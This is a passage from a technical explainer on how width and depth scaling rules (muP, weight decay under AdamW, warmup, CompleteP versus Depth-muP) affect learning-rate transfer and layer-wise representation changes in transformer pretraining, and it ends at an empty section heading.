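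The researchers therefore measured the two terms separately in GPT-style models with widths of 256 to 4,096 and 30 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For both terms, they used alignment in the spectral norm, a ratio with a maximum of 1. (They call this norm the operator norm and rescale it for layer size, but the rescaling cancels out of the ratio.) They reported results for the last normalization layer, a feed-forward layer and the output layer.

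Alignment tended to fall during training, but by a similar proportion at each width. After about 2,000 batches, the exponents relating alignment to width were much closer to 0 than to −0.5, the value that would explain the learning-rate gap. For the first step alone, the exponents were 0.01 in the normalization layer and −0.08 in the other two. Over a 16-fold increase in width, an exponent of −0.08 means a 20% drop in alignment, compared with 75% for −0.5.

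This is good evidence against weak alignment as the main explanation, at least for runs of this length. The paper instead attributes the large learning rates to the cross-entropy loss, which converts the output scores into probabilities, so the scores can grow with width without destabilizing the hidden layers. The evidence for stable alignment is less complete. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* disputes that alignment stays stable beyond the start of training. In the refined check on small networks trained with Adam on CIFAR-10, up to a width of about 8,000, the spectral norms of the updates followed the theory, but the layers' own changes did not follow it exactly. This suggests that alignment was varying with width.

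The root-mean-square version of alignment can also mislead when applied to ΔW alone, since accumulating rank can lower it. Suppose training adds up 100 rank-one updates in perpendicular directions, each with a spectral norm of 1. The total still has a spectral norm of 1, but its Frobenius norm is √100 = 10. An input along one of those directions gets the maximum stretch, so its alignment in the spectral norm is 1, but its root-mean-square alignment is a tenth of what it would be after a single update. A decline in this measure therefore doesn't show that the layer has stopped acting on its inputs.

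For someone monitoring a single run, spectral alignment's fall over time matters more than its weak dependence on width. As alignment falls, the spectral norm of the accumulated update increasingly overstates the layer's own change. Directly measuring ΔW x_t avoids this overstatement.

The output layer is a special case because its inherited change is aligned too. The gradient reaches the earlier layers through the output weights, so training moves the representations in directions to which those weights respond strongly. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the alignment between the initial output weights and the change in their input hardly varied with width. The scores can therefore change a lot even if the output layer is frozen.

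### Running the check

The check needs a probe set, a reference checkpoint and three products for each matrix:

- W_0 x_0, from running the reference network on the probe set
- W_t x_t, from running the current network on the same inputs
- W_0 x_t, from applying the old matrix to the current network's activations

The inherited change is the third product minus the first, and the layer's own change is the second minus the third. Two ordinary forward passes give the first two products. The third takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer, which must apply the old matrix to the current activations, because running the whole old network again would just reproduce W_0 x_0.

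The reference copy of the weights takes up the most storage. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters at two bytes each, it is 2.8 gigabytes, while the inputs to one layer of width 4,096 take up about 4 megabytes for 512 tokens. When updates are small, it is safer to compute ΔW in 32-bit arithmetic and then multiply it by the inputs than to subtract two nearly equal outputs, because rounding can erase their difference.

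The same procedure works for a single step if the previous step's weights serve as the reference. For a residual block, one evaluates the old block on the new stream instead of multiplying by an old matrix. Dividing each part by the length of the reference output makes layers of different sizes easier to compare.

The researchers have released a PyTorch implementation, *torch-module-monitor*, on PyPI. It compares a model in training with a stored reference model, lets the user select layers by name and includes a worked example of the refined check. Its developers describe it as research code for small to medium networks, and they tested the check only on a single GPU. The package does not combine activation measurements across several GPUs, so a team training a large model would have to add that feature or analyse saved checkpoints separately.

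A large change from a layer's own learning can be hard to interpret. If every weight in a matrix shrinks by 10%, the layer's own change is 10% of what the old weights would have produced, but the direction of the output stays the same. A normalization step immediately afterwards would remove the difference.

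## Language-model pretraining: how weight decay changes what an update does

AdamW, a version of Adam common in language-model training, shrinks the weights slightly at every step. It multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is a setting called weight decay, and then takes the usual Adam step. If a normalization layer cancels the shrinkage, the network computes the same function as before, but the next update is larger relative to the weights. In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of several widths and recorded how far each update moved the weights and the layers' outputs.

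### The alignment ratio

A linear layer computes Y = WX, where each column of X is the layer's input for one token in the batch. Over one training step, the weights change by ΔW, and the output for the same inputs changes by ΔY = ΔW X. Kosson and colleagues call ‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ the relative representation change. All norms are Frobenius norms. This ratio excludes the change the layer inherits through its inputs, which the refined coordinate check measures separately.

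Two alignments connect this quantity to the weights:

update alignment = ‖ΔW X‖ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖X‖)

weight alignment = ‖W X‖ / (‖W‖ ‖X‖)

Each lies between 0 and 1 and is high if the rows of the matrix point in similar directions to the inputs. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels ‖X‖ and gives an exact identity:

relative representation change = (update alignment / weight alignment) × relative weight update

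The fraction in brackets is the alignment ratio. For a random weight matrix with C inputs, the weight alignment is about 1/√C. A single-example update has an alignment of 1, so the ratio is about √C, or 32 in the earlier example of a layer 1,024 wide.

µP assumes that the ratio keeps growing as √C. Going from a width of 128 to 2,048 would then make it four times larger, so the relative weight update should be four times smaller. Under Adam this takes a learning rate 16 times smaller, because a step moves every entry by about η at any width, while the typical initial weight is itself four times smaller in the wider network.

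### Scale invariance and angular updates

Suppose a layer outputs (3, 4) and a normalization layer then divides this vector by its length, giving (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the first layer's weights changes its output to (6, 8), which also normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). Weights are called scale-invariant if multiplying them by any positive number leaves the network's function unchanged.

An update that adds (−0.4, 0.3) to the output turns the original vector by 5.7 degrees but the doubled one by only 2.9 degrees. The update's absolute norm is the same in both cases, so a log of absolute norms would not show this difference. The relative weight update would show it, because it halves along with the angle.

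For scale-invariant weights, we can also measure the angular update, which is the angle between a neuron's weight vector before and after a step. For a small step perpendicular to the weights, this angle in radians roughly equals the relative update. Doubling the weights halves the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, the step is then half as long and the weights are twice as large, so the angular update falls to a quarter. Adam rescales the gradient, which keeps the step the same length, so its angular update only halves.

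Transformers usually normalize a block's input rather than its output, so most of their matrices are not exactly scale-invariant. The normalization layer's trainable multipliers can still compensate for differences in matrix size. In the 2,048-wide models of Kosson and colleagues, they did so almost perfectly for the query matrix (part of the attention block), but they did not fully correct the size of the block's output, which varied with weight decay.

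### The weight-decay equilibrium

Weight decay shrinks the weights while gradient steps tend to lengthen them. To find where the two balance, assume that each gradient step is perpendicular to the current weights. This holds exactly for the gradient of scale-invariant weights, because moving along the weights' own direction only rescales them and can't change the loss. Let ρ be the root-mean-square entry of W, and let Adam move a typical entry by η. By Pythagoras's theorem,

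ρ_new² = (1 − ηλ)² ρ² + η²

The decay removes about 2ηλρ² and the gradient step adds η². These are equal when

ρ = √(η / 2λ)

and the relative weight update, η/ρ, is then

relative weight update = √(2ηλ)

The learning rate and the weight decay affect the relative update only through their product. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) gives this formula for AdamW's equilibrium norm. The formula ignores how momentum spreads each gradient over several steps, so it is better for comparing settings than for predicting logged values.

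When µP lowers the learning rate η for a wider network, the weight decay λ is commonly set in one of two ways. Standard weight decay keeps λ the same, while independent weight decay multiplies λ by the factor by which µP divides η, so their product stays constant. The table applies the formulas to settings from the study, at the peak learning rate.

| Quantity | Width 128 | Width 2,048, standard decay | Width 2,048, independent decay |
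|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Relative update with initial weights | 9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Relative update at equilibrium | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Typical weight at equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |

Both wide networks start with relative updates a quarter the size of the narrow network's, as µP prescribes. This gap persists under standard decay but closes under independent decay. Independent decay therefore overrides µP's scaling, even though engineers had adopted it because it made µP work better.

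Without weight decay, the weights keep growing, so the relative update shrinks even when every step is as long as the first. It eventually falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. After 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate, it is about 1% regardless of the learning rate, provided the initial weights no longer matter.

The balance also shifts during training. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) describes weights that overshoot an equilibrium determined mainly by the optimizer's settings, then relax towards it. It attributes the overshoot to early updates that point partly along the weights, contrary to the assumption that updates are perpendicular to them. A falling learning rate also lowers the equilibrium. In the Muon experiments in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the weight norm peaked early and then fell to about 0.05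 under constant weight decay, but stayed near 0.20 when the researchers scaled the decay. A shrinking weight norm late in a run can therefore reflect the learning-rate schedule.

### What happened during pretraining

Kosson and colleagues trained models with the LLaMA architecture, a widely copied transformer design, on web text. The models had 20 transformer blocks and widths from 128 to 2,048, and the largest had about a billion parameters. Each run took 20,000 steps of about a million tokens. The learning rate rose over the first 10% of steps and then fell linearly to zero.

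Under µP's assumptions, the alignment ratio should be about 11 at width 128 and 45 at width 2,048. The measured ratio depended on width at the start of training but soon fell to about 1 at both widths. Halfway through training, it was close to 1 in every type of layer. The ratio fell in the same way without weight decay, so decay did not cause the fall.

One explanation for a ratio near 1 is that the weights come to consist mostly of recent updates. If ηλ stayed at 0.0008, the initial weights would shrink to 2% of their original size within 5,000 steps. If recent updates are about as well aligned with the inputs as the current one, the weight alignment and the update alignment should be similar.

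This changes how to read a log of relative weight updates. At width 2,048, a 1% relative update would change the layer's output by 45% if the ratio were 45, but by only 1% once the ratio is 1. The Frobenius log badly understates the layer's own change at the start, but tracks its one-step changes fairly well for most of the run.

Once the alignment ratio no longer depends on width, equal relative weight updates produce equal relative representation changes. Independent decay kept both nearly equal across widths for most of training. Under standard decay, the wide network's representations changed much more slowly than the narrow one's. The main exception under independent decay was the output matrix of the first attention block, where the narrow network's ratio settled noticeably lower, and the reason is unknown.

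Absolute representation change was a less reliable measure. Even under independent decay, it differed across widths for several matrices that write to the residual stream, although the best learning rate transferred well.

The table shows the best base learning rate at each width, before µP divides it by the increase in width. The researchers tried values a factor of two apart.

| Width | Independent decay | Standard decay | No decay |
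|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 512 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Under standard decay, the best base learning rate rose eightfold. By the equilibrium formula, that increase raises the wide network's relative update from 1% to 2.8%, most of the way to the 4% that independent decay would have given it. When the learning rate was tuned separately at width 2,048, validation loss was almost the same under standard decay (2.798) and independent decay (2.801). With independent decay, however, an engineer can tune the learning rate on the narrow model and reuse it on the wide one.

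In a separate experiment without weight decay, the researchers held each weight vector at its initial length and set the size of the relative updates directly. In runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps, the best relative update size was roughly the same at every width. In runs of 100 steps, it fell with width, much as µP predicts. This is strong evidence that µP's assumption holds at the beginning of training and then fails.

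Other work supports keeping the product of learning rate and weight decay constant as width grows, within limits. Chickering and colleagues derived the same rule by requiring the decay and gradient parts of a step to stay in proportion. *Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found that the rule worked for graph neural networks at a fixed batch and dataset size. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that the best learning rate still falls as width grows if larger models also train for more steps. Kosson and colleagues did not test this case, since they trained every width for the same number of steps.

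### Why large batches weaken alignment

In a batch, the other examples' gradients also change the output for a given example. If the inputs are unrelated, each of these gradients has an effect about √C times smaller than that of the example's own gradient, where C is the layer's input width. But in a batch of B examples, the B − 1 other effects add randomly, so their sum grows as √B. If B is much larger than C, this sum is larger than the effect of the example's own gradient.

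In a language model, every token counts as an example. The study's batches held 1,048,576 tokens, while its layers had at most 6,144 inputs. µP's theory describes the opposite case, in which the batch size is fixed and the width goes to infinity.

Kosson and colleagues modelled a single neuron and found that

update alignment ≈ √(1/C + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ))

where φ is the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio: the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared deviation from it. Early in training the examples push the weights in similar directions and φ is high. Later their gradients disagree more and φ falls.

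With the study's batch size and φ = 0.1, the formula gives an update alignment of about 0.31 at width 128 and 0.30 at width 2,048. If the weights still have their random alignment of 1/√C, the alignment ratios are 3.6 and 14, which differ by nearly the factor of four µP assumes. With φ = 0, the update alignments are 0.088 and 0.022, and the ratio is 1 at both widths.

The model uses plain gradient descent and idealized random inputs, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, the model explains how the width dependence can disappear without a change in batch size or weight decay.

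### Comparing the two alignment findings

Haas and colleagues reported in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that alignment barely depends on width during transformer training. Kosson and colleagues found that update alignment becomes strongly dependent on width. The two groups measured different things:

| | Kosson and colleagues | Haas and colleagues |
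|---|---|---|
| Weight update | One step | Accumulated since initialization |
| Norm behind the main conclusion | Frobenius | Spectral |
| Tokens per step | 1,048,576 | 131,072 |
| Part of training measured | Nearly all of 20,000 steps | About the first 2,000 steps |

The results do not conflict as measurements. The choice of norm alone could produce both. For a single input, the two alignments are related by

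spectral alignment = Frobenius alignment × √(stable rank of ΔW)

A square update of width n filled with independent random numbers has a Frobenius alignment of about 1/√n with an unrelated input, which falls as width grows. Its stable rank is about n/4, so its spectral alignment is about 1/2 at any width. A spectral alignment that stays constant across widths therefore doesn't show that an update acts on its inputs more strongly than random noise would.

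Kosson and colleagues suggest that the choice between one-step and accumulated updates could also matter. Suppose the first 100 steps each move the weights by 1 in the same direction, and the next 900 each move them by 1 in unrelated directions. The early steps add up to 100, and the later ones to about √900 = 30. The accumulated update still points almost entirely in the early direction, so it can stay well aligned with the inputs long after individual steps have lost their alignment.

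The groups disagree about why large learning rates work in wide networks. Haas and colleagues rule out weak alignment and credit the cross-entropy loss. But a constant spectral alignment can't by itself determine how the learning rate should scale, because Adam's learning rate fixes the size of an update's entries, and the update's spectral norm also depends on how many directions it uses. Haas and colleagues' direct measurements of the layers' own changes are better evidence for µP's scaling, but they cover only the first 700 steps, when the learning rate was still rising.

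In some models, the right assumption may lie between no alignment and full alignment. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) assumed an alignment exponent of 3/4, halfway between the values for those two cases. This exponent matched the paper's measurements, and the resulting learning rates transferred across widths.

### Learning-rate warmup

If µP is right only at the start of training, its main benefit may be to keep the first updates small. Kosson and colleagues compared µP plus independent decay with a run that had the same product ηλ but no µP scaling. At width 2,048, µP made the first relative updates 16 times smaller, and the difference then gradually disappeared. This works like learning-rate warmup, which starts training at a low learning rate and raises it over the first steps.

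An explicit warmup could largely replace µP's scaling, but its shape mattered. When the extra warmup factor rose exponentially, the best learning rate was 0.008 at widths of 128, 512 and 2,048. With a linear warmup over half the run, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.004 across these widths. The researchers suggest that a linear warmup raises the learning rate before the alignment ratio has fallen.

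Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) had earlier examined in what sense the first updates are too large, in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with different lengths of warmup and found that skipping warmup left a lasting gap in the loss. They then changed the optimizer to control update size by three measures, and tested each time whether warmup still helped.

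The researchers first examined the norm of the weight update. Adam's first steps are unusually long because it scales up its running average of gradients to correct for that average starting at zero. With unrelated gradients and the study's settings, this correction makes the first step about 4.4 times longer than a later one. When they switched to an optimizer whose steps have a fixed norm at a given learning rate, warmup still helped. The initial weights were small, so even these steps turned them through large angles.

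Next they controlled the angular update by making the size of each step proportional to the norm of the weights, then rescaling the weights to their original norm. This narrowed the gap between runs with and without warmup but did not close it. The relative representation change was still large at the start because the examples' gradients pointed in such similar directions. By the paper's formula, with a batch of 480 and a layer 768 wide, an update of a given norm changes the outputs about 17 times as much when all the gradients point in the same direction as when they are unrelated.

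Finally, they scaled each update by the factor this formula gave for the measured signal-to-noise ratio, after which warmup no longer helped. Of the three measures, the effect on representations came closest to explaining why warmup works, although the test relied on a predicted change in representations and did not control that change directly.

The corrected optimizer also reached a slightly worse loss than the best runs with warmup. The batch was so large for the measured signal-to-noise ratio that the correction kept shrinking updates through most of training and distorted the planned learning-rate decay. Higher momentum and a smaller first step also removed the need for warmup, but only when combined with angular control. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi still recommend a short warmup because they tested these methods mainly on one small model.

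## Very deep residual networks: small steps in every layer

µP keeps each layer's update large enough to change its features noticeably, however wide the network is. In a very deep residual network that is too much, because every block adds its change to the same residual stream. In a stable network with L blocks, the update to each block's weights can move the stream by only about 1/L of its length, up to a constant factor. With 64 blocks, that is 1.6%. A log of individual blocks would show small changes everywhere, even if the network as a whole were learning as fast as it safely could.

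### Why each block gets a share of 1/L

Suppose the stream has length 1, and a training step gives each of 64 blocks an update that moves the stream by 1/64. If all these changes point in the same direction, they add up to 64 × 1/64 = 1. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about √64 × 1/64 = 1/8. Blocks with unrelated updates could therefore take steps eight times larger, and the total change would still be about 1.

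In practice, the updates to neighbouring blocks do push the residual stream in similar directions. The gradient of the loss travels back along the stream and each block alters it only slightly, so neighbouring blocks receive almost the same gradient.

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) gave an early statement of the resulting rule in *Fixup Initialization*, where they wanted to train residual networks without normalization layers. They showed that gradient steps in different blocks change the network's output in highly correlated directions, so these changes add up. For a step with learning rate η to change the output by an amount proportional to η at any depth, each of the L blocks should contribute about η/L.

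Fixup achieves this through the initial weights. In a block with two weight layers, it divides the usual initial weights of the first layer by √L and sets the second layer to zero. For example, in a network with L = 64 blocks, a one-dimensional block with an input of 1 might have a first weight of 1/8 and a second weight of 0. The gradient for the second weight is proportional to the signal it receives, which is 1/8, so a step changes that weight by about η/8. The new weight multiplies the same signal of 1/8, so the block's output changes by about η/64.

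Every block in such a network outputs zero before training, so a block's residual increment at any later checkpoint equals the change in that increment since initialization. This is not true of most networks.

Zhang and colleagues tested Fixup on CIFAR-10 in networks of up to 10,000 layers. After one pass through the training data, networks with Fixup matched the test accuracy of networks with batch normalization, while two other ways of rescaling the network failed at the same learning rate beyond 100 layers. This shows that the early updates are stable, but one pass is too short to tell us much about how accurate a 10,000-layer network can eventually become.

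### Random increments and aligned updates

The increments that blocks produce before training come from independent random weights, so they point in unrelated directions and their sum grows only as √L. Each initial increment can therefore be as large as 1/√L, although each update must stay near 1/L. This leaves some freedom in choosing how strongly a block should write to the stream. Depth-scaling rules usually set that strength with a multiplier:

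h_l = h_(l−1) + L^(−α) F_l(h_(l−1))

Here F_l is the block's computation before scaling, and α is an exponent between 0.5 and 1. In a 64-block network, the multiplier is 1/8 at α = 0.5 and 1/64 at α = 1.

Dey and colleagues calculate how the stream grows at initialization in a simple residual network. With the usual initial weights for ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero), each block multiplies the average squared activation by 1 + L^(−2α). Over 64 blocks, the total factor is 2^64 without a multiplier, 2.7 at α = 0.5 and 1.02 at α = 1. For any α below 0.5, the factor grows without limit as the network gets deeper.

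The learning rate then has to keep the updates at 1/L. Adam moves each weight by about η whatever the size of the gradient, so a block's own change is proportional to L^(−α) η. Adding L aligned changes gives L^(1−α) η, which stays constant with depth if

η ∝ L^(α−1)

(This exponent has the opposite sign in one sentence of the paper, but the derivation and the table of settings both use α − 1.) With 64 blocks, the rule divides the learning rate by 8 at α = 0.5 and leaves it unchanged at α = 1.

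The two exponents also differ in how much a block's increment changes because its input has changed. If training changes the incoming stream by an amount comparable to its length, the block's old weights turn this into a change of about L^(−α) in the increment. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* estimates the total by treating these changes as independent across blocks. For 64 blocks and a stream of length 1, the approximate sizes are as follows.

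| Quantity | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial increment of one block | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Own change in one increment | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Inherited change in one increment | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Sum of own changes over all blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of inherited changes over all blocks | 1 | 1/8 |

At α = 0.5, the inherited change in an increment is eight times as large as the block's own change, so comparing a block's increments at two checkpoints would show mostly the effect of earlier blocks. The block's own change is easy to overlook, but across all 64 blocks these changes together matter as much as the inherited ones because they point in similar directions. These figures are scaling estimates, and constant factors in a real network could alter them considerably.

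### The three requirements of CompleteP

Dey and colleagues recommend α = 1 and call the resulting set of rules CompleteP. They derive it from three requirements on a network whose width and depth both grow:

- Stable initialization: the typical size of the stream's entries stays constant, and the output doesn't blow up.
- Maximal residual stream update: each block's weight update contributes about 1/L to the change in the stream, while the embedding and the output layer each contribute a constant amount.
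- Complete feature learning: neither the output nor any hidden layer is lazy with respect to any subset of the weights.

Stable initialization requires an exponent α of at least 0.5. The update requirement rules out α above 1, because the learning rate would then have to grow with depth and the signals inside the blocks would blow up. Any α from 0.5 to 1 satisfies both requirements if the learning rate follows the formula above, but only α = 1 also gives complete feature learning.

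The argument for it uses a toy network of width 1, whose blocks have two weights each:

h_new = h + L^(−α) w₂ w₁ h

To see the sizes involved, set w₁, w₂ and h to 1, and let training increase both weights by δ = L^(α−1). With the input fixed, the block's output changes by

L^(−α) (δ + δ + δ²)

Each δ is the effect of changing one weight while the other stays at its old value. These are the first-order contributions, and their sum is what the linear approximation predicts. The δ² term appears only because both weights changed. A first-order contribution has size L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L for any α, but the second-order contribution has size L^(α−2). For L = 64:

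| Quantity | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Block multiplier | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Change in each weight | 1/8 | 1 |
| First-order contribution of each weight | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Second-order contribution | 1/512 | 1/64 |
| Second-order contribution divided by the linear prediction | 1/16 | 1/2 |

At 1,024 blocks, the last ratio would be 1/64 for α = 0.5 and still 1/2 for α = 1. As a network with α = 0.5 gets deeper, each block behaves more like its linear approximation, even though the sum of the blocks' changes doesn't shrink.

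We therefore can't tell from the size of a representation change whether a block is lazy. In the toy example, we can make the two representation changes equal by reducing the weight change at α = 1 from 1 to 0.77. Both blocks then move the stream by 0.033, so measuring on a probe set would give the same figure for each. But the actual change exceeds the linear prediction by 6% in one block and by 38% in the other.

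The relative weight update does distinguish them, since it is 12.5% for α = 0.5 and 77% for α = 1. In the toy block, the second-order contribution is the initial increment multiplied by the relative updates of both weights. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* derives the same relation between norms for blocks with any fixed number of matrices. Logging the weights can thus give information about laziness that plotting representation changes does not. This information is only a partial guide in a transformer block, because attention, normalization and other nonlinear functions also affect how the output responds to the weights.

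### The linearization test

A direct test compares the actual change in a layer with the change its linear approximation predicts. Choose a set of weights, apply their update while leaving all other weights alone, and compute

|Δh − Δh_lin| / |Δh_lin|

Here Δh_lin is the change predicted from the layer's sensitivity to those weights at their starting values. The layer is lazy with respect to the chosen weights, in the sense of Dey and colleagues, if this ratio goes to zero as width and depth grow. (They exclude cases where the layer is exactly linear in the weights at finite size, since nothing is then lost as the network grows.)

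Standard machine-learning software can compute the linear prediction by automatic differentiation. A rougher method is to apply 1% of the update, measure the change and multiply it by 100. The step should be small enough to make the higher-order terms negligible, but not so small that rounding errors become a problem.

A single measurement can't show whether the layer is lazy, because the definition depends on how the ratio changes with depth. In the toy network with α = 0.5, the ratio is 1/16 with 64 blocks and 1/32 with 256. The first ratio shows that the block is close to linear at that depth, but it takes a second network of a different depth to show whether the nonlinear part is disappearing.

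Dey and colleagues ran the test on the toy network. At α = 0.5 the ratio fell as 1/√L, as predicted, and at α = 1 it did not vanish. Networks with no depth multiplier diverged once they were deep enough. This experiment confirms the algebra in a model with one activation per layer, but it doesn't measure how nonlinear a trained transformer's blocks are.

A network can avoid being lazy as a whole even when each block is nearly linear in its own weights. Suppose each of 64 blocks multiplies the stream by 1 + w/64, and training raises every w from 0 to 1. Each block is exactly linear in its own weight, but the final output rises from 1 to (1 + 1/64)^64, or about 2.7, while the linear approximation in all the weights predicts 2. The two values differ because the changes in separate blocks multiply one another. Complete feature learning is stricter than feature learning in the network as a whole,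 since it applies even to the weights of a single block.

### What happened in language-model training

The evidence that α = 1 works better comes from full training runs. Dey and colleagues trained transformers with width 256 and 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens of text. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, so the deepest model had 256 residual blocks. They defined the multiplier relative to a two-layer model, which makes it 1/64 for a 128-layer model at α = 1.

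Only CompleteP kept the best learning rate and initial weight size stable across these depths. With settings tuned on the two-layer model, only CompleteP gave consistently lower loss as the models got deeper. A second set of runs used 20 training tokens per parameter. The choice of learning rate mattered much less in these runs, but CompleteP still gave the lowest losses without further learning-rate tuning.

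The researchers then compared models with about 1.5 billion parameters (excluding the embedding and output weights) but different shapes. The best shape they found had 32 layers, and the deepest had 179. In the table, a negative saving means the method needed more computation than µP to reach the same loss.

| Model and measure | µP | α = 0.5 | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984: validation loss | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
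| 32 layers: computation saved | 0% | −19.6% | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832: validation loss | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| 179 layers: computation saved | 0% | −23.7% | 34.4% |

The losses are direct measurements, but the savings also depend on a curve relating loss to computation, which the researchers fitted to three model sizes. The 179-layer models averaged 54.3% accuracy across six downstream tasks with CompleteP, 52.0% with µP and 50.1% with α = 0.5.

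µP adjusts for width but not for depth, so part of the gap is the cost of reusing settings from a shallow model. Dey and colleagues themselves attribute µP's growing disadvantage in deep models to mistuned settings. For someone who can't afford to tune a deep model, that cost is real. It doesn't show how the three methods would compare if each had its best learning rate at every depth.

The same qualification applies to α = 0.5. In the 300-million-token runs, its best learning rate rose with depth. Deeper models with α = 0.5 took longer and longer to overtake shallower ones at the learning rate that suited CompleteP, but they reached lower losses at a rate four times higher. This fits the idea that nearly linear blocks need larger weight changes than the scaling rule gives them. But changing α also changes the initial increments, so the experiment can't isolate laziness as the cause. Dey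 and colleagues present laziness as one possible explanation.

An ordinary coordinate check couldn't distinguish the two exponents, although α = 1 did better later in training. Dey and colleagues measured the size of the final stream over ten training steps at several depths. Networks with α = 0.5 failed at first because earlier versions of the rule hadn't adjusted the learning rates of the normalization layers and biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) for depth. Once the researchers adjusted these rates, both exponents kept the activations at a size that didn't depend on depth.

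Gradient norms can mislead in a different way. The multiplier scales the gradients inside each block by L^(−α), or 1/64 in a 64-block network at α = 1. Adam's rescaling cancels this reduction, so the weights move as far as they would without the multiplier. (CompleteP also shrinks the small constant in Adam's denominator, which would otherwise become too large relative to the gradients.) A fixed gradient threshold, like the one *GradES* uses to freeze matrices, could therefore stop training sooner in a deeper network even if its updates were just as large.

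### The case for α = 0.5

*Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper from the one on the spectral condition for width, argues for α = 0.5. Its rule, Depth-µP, divides both the block outputs and Adam's learning rate by √L. This gives the random initial weights as much influence as a stable network allows, without making the updates any smaller.

The researchers value this influence because it makes neighbouring layers differ more. They measure feature diversity by comparing the stream at two depths separated by a small fraction ε of the network. In the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, the difference is about √ε under Depth-µP and about ε when the exponent α is above 0.5. Passing through 1% of the blocks would therefore change the stream by roughly 10% under Depth-µP and 1% with the larger exponents. The researchers call networks with these larger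 exponents "redundant", because nearby layers have almost the same output and the network seems to waste parameters.

Feature diversity, like a residual increment, measures a difference between layers, not a change during training. Some of the diversity under Depth-µP comes from the random initial weights, so a large difference between neighbouring layers doesn't show that they have learned different things. Training experiments are needed to determine whether the extra diversity helps.

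To test Depth-µP, Yang and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10. These were residual networks with 8 to 1,024 blocks, a width of 256 and one weight matrix per block. Under Depth-µP, the best learning rate stayed near 0.001 in networks with 64 or more blocks, and the training loss kept falling as depth increased. With standard scaling, the best learning rate shifted substantially as the networks got deeper.

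Their theory also covers blocks with a single weight matrix, with proofs for linear networks and heuristic arguments for nonlinear ones. For blocks with two or more matrices, they found problems with every infinite-depth scaling they considered, in simple networks and in a transformer trained on web text. They concluded that settings could not truly transfer across depth in such networks. The 2-to-128-layer experiment with CompleteP is good evidence against that conclusion, at least for the range of depths people use.

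Depth-µP preserves feature learning in the limit it was designed for. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) derive equations for how representations and gradients change in infinitely deep networks with one matrix per block, in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*. The backward pass reuses the weights of the forward pass, which creates correlations between representations and gradients and complicates the derivation. They prove that in a network with L blocks, these correlations contribute only about 1/L² per block during training, compared with 1/L for the main effect of the update. With 64 blocks, the correlation terms add up to about 1/64, while the main terms add up to about 1.

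Yao and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by giving the backward pass an independent copy of the initial weights. The losses of the altered and ordinary networks stayed close under Depth-µP, even at moderate depth, but grew apart without depth scaling. The theory assumes gradient descent on one example at a time, a fixed number of steps and some conditions on the limiting equations. It doesn't cover transformers, Adam or blocks with several matrices, so it doesn't conflict with the results for CompleteP.

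### One weight matrix or several

The number of matrices in a block explains much of the disagreement, according to *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*. Consider a block with multiplier a and two matrices, W₁ and W₂. The analysis asks for three effects of the update to have size 1/L: the effect of changing W₁ alone, the effect of changing W₂ alone, and the extra effect of changing both. Using spectral norms rescaled for layer size, this means

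a ‖W₂‖ ‖ΔW₁‖ ∝ 1/L

a ‖ΔW₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ∝ 1/L

a ‖ΔW₂‖ ‖ΔW₁‖ ∝ 1/L

Multiplying the first two conditions and dividing by the last gives

a ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ∝ 1/L

If the initial matrices have rescaled norms that don't depend on depth, the multiplier must be proportional to 1/L, as in CompleteP. The same conditions make the relative weight update constant with depth. Adding more matrices to each block doesn't change the result.

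A block with one matrix has no second-order term of this kind. Its multiplier can be anything up to about 1/√L, which allows both α = 0.5 and α = 1. The framework does not determine which is better for networks made of these blocks.

The derivation doesn't prove that transformers need α = 1 for stability. With α = 0.5, the second-order term is smaller than 1/L, which is safe. Requiring it to be as large as the first-order terms reflects a preference for updates with the greatest possible effect. Dey and colleagues build a similar preference into complete feature learning, so the two derivations agree partly because their requirements are similar. Both also start from simplified networks. The spectral analysis considers one update to a linear network, then adds assumptions to extend the result to nonlinear networks and several updates.

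Its experiments training GPT-2-style language models provide separate evidence. The scaling for blocks with two or more matrices gave stable feature learning, and its settings transferred across width and depth. Standard scaling and the Depth-µP-style rule often became unstable or failed to transfer. Dey and colleagues had also seen instability at α = 0.5 until they corrected the learning rates of a few small parameters, so a failure to train may be due to implementation details as well as the exponent.

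### Complete Scion

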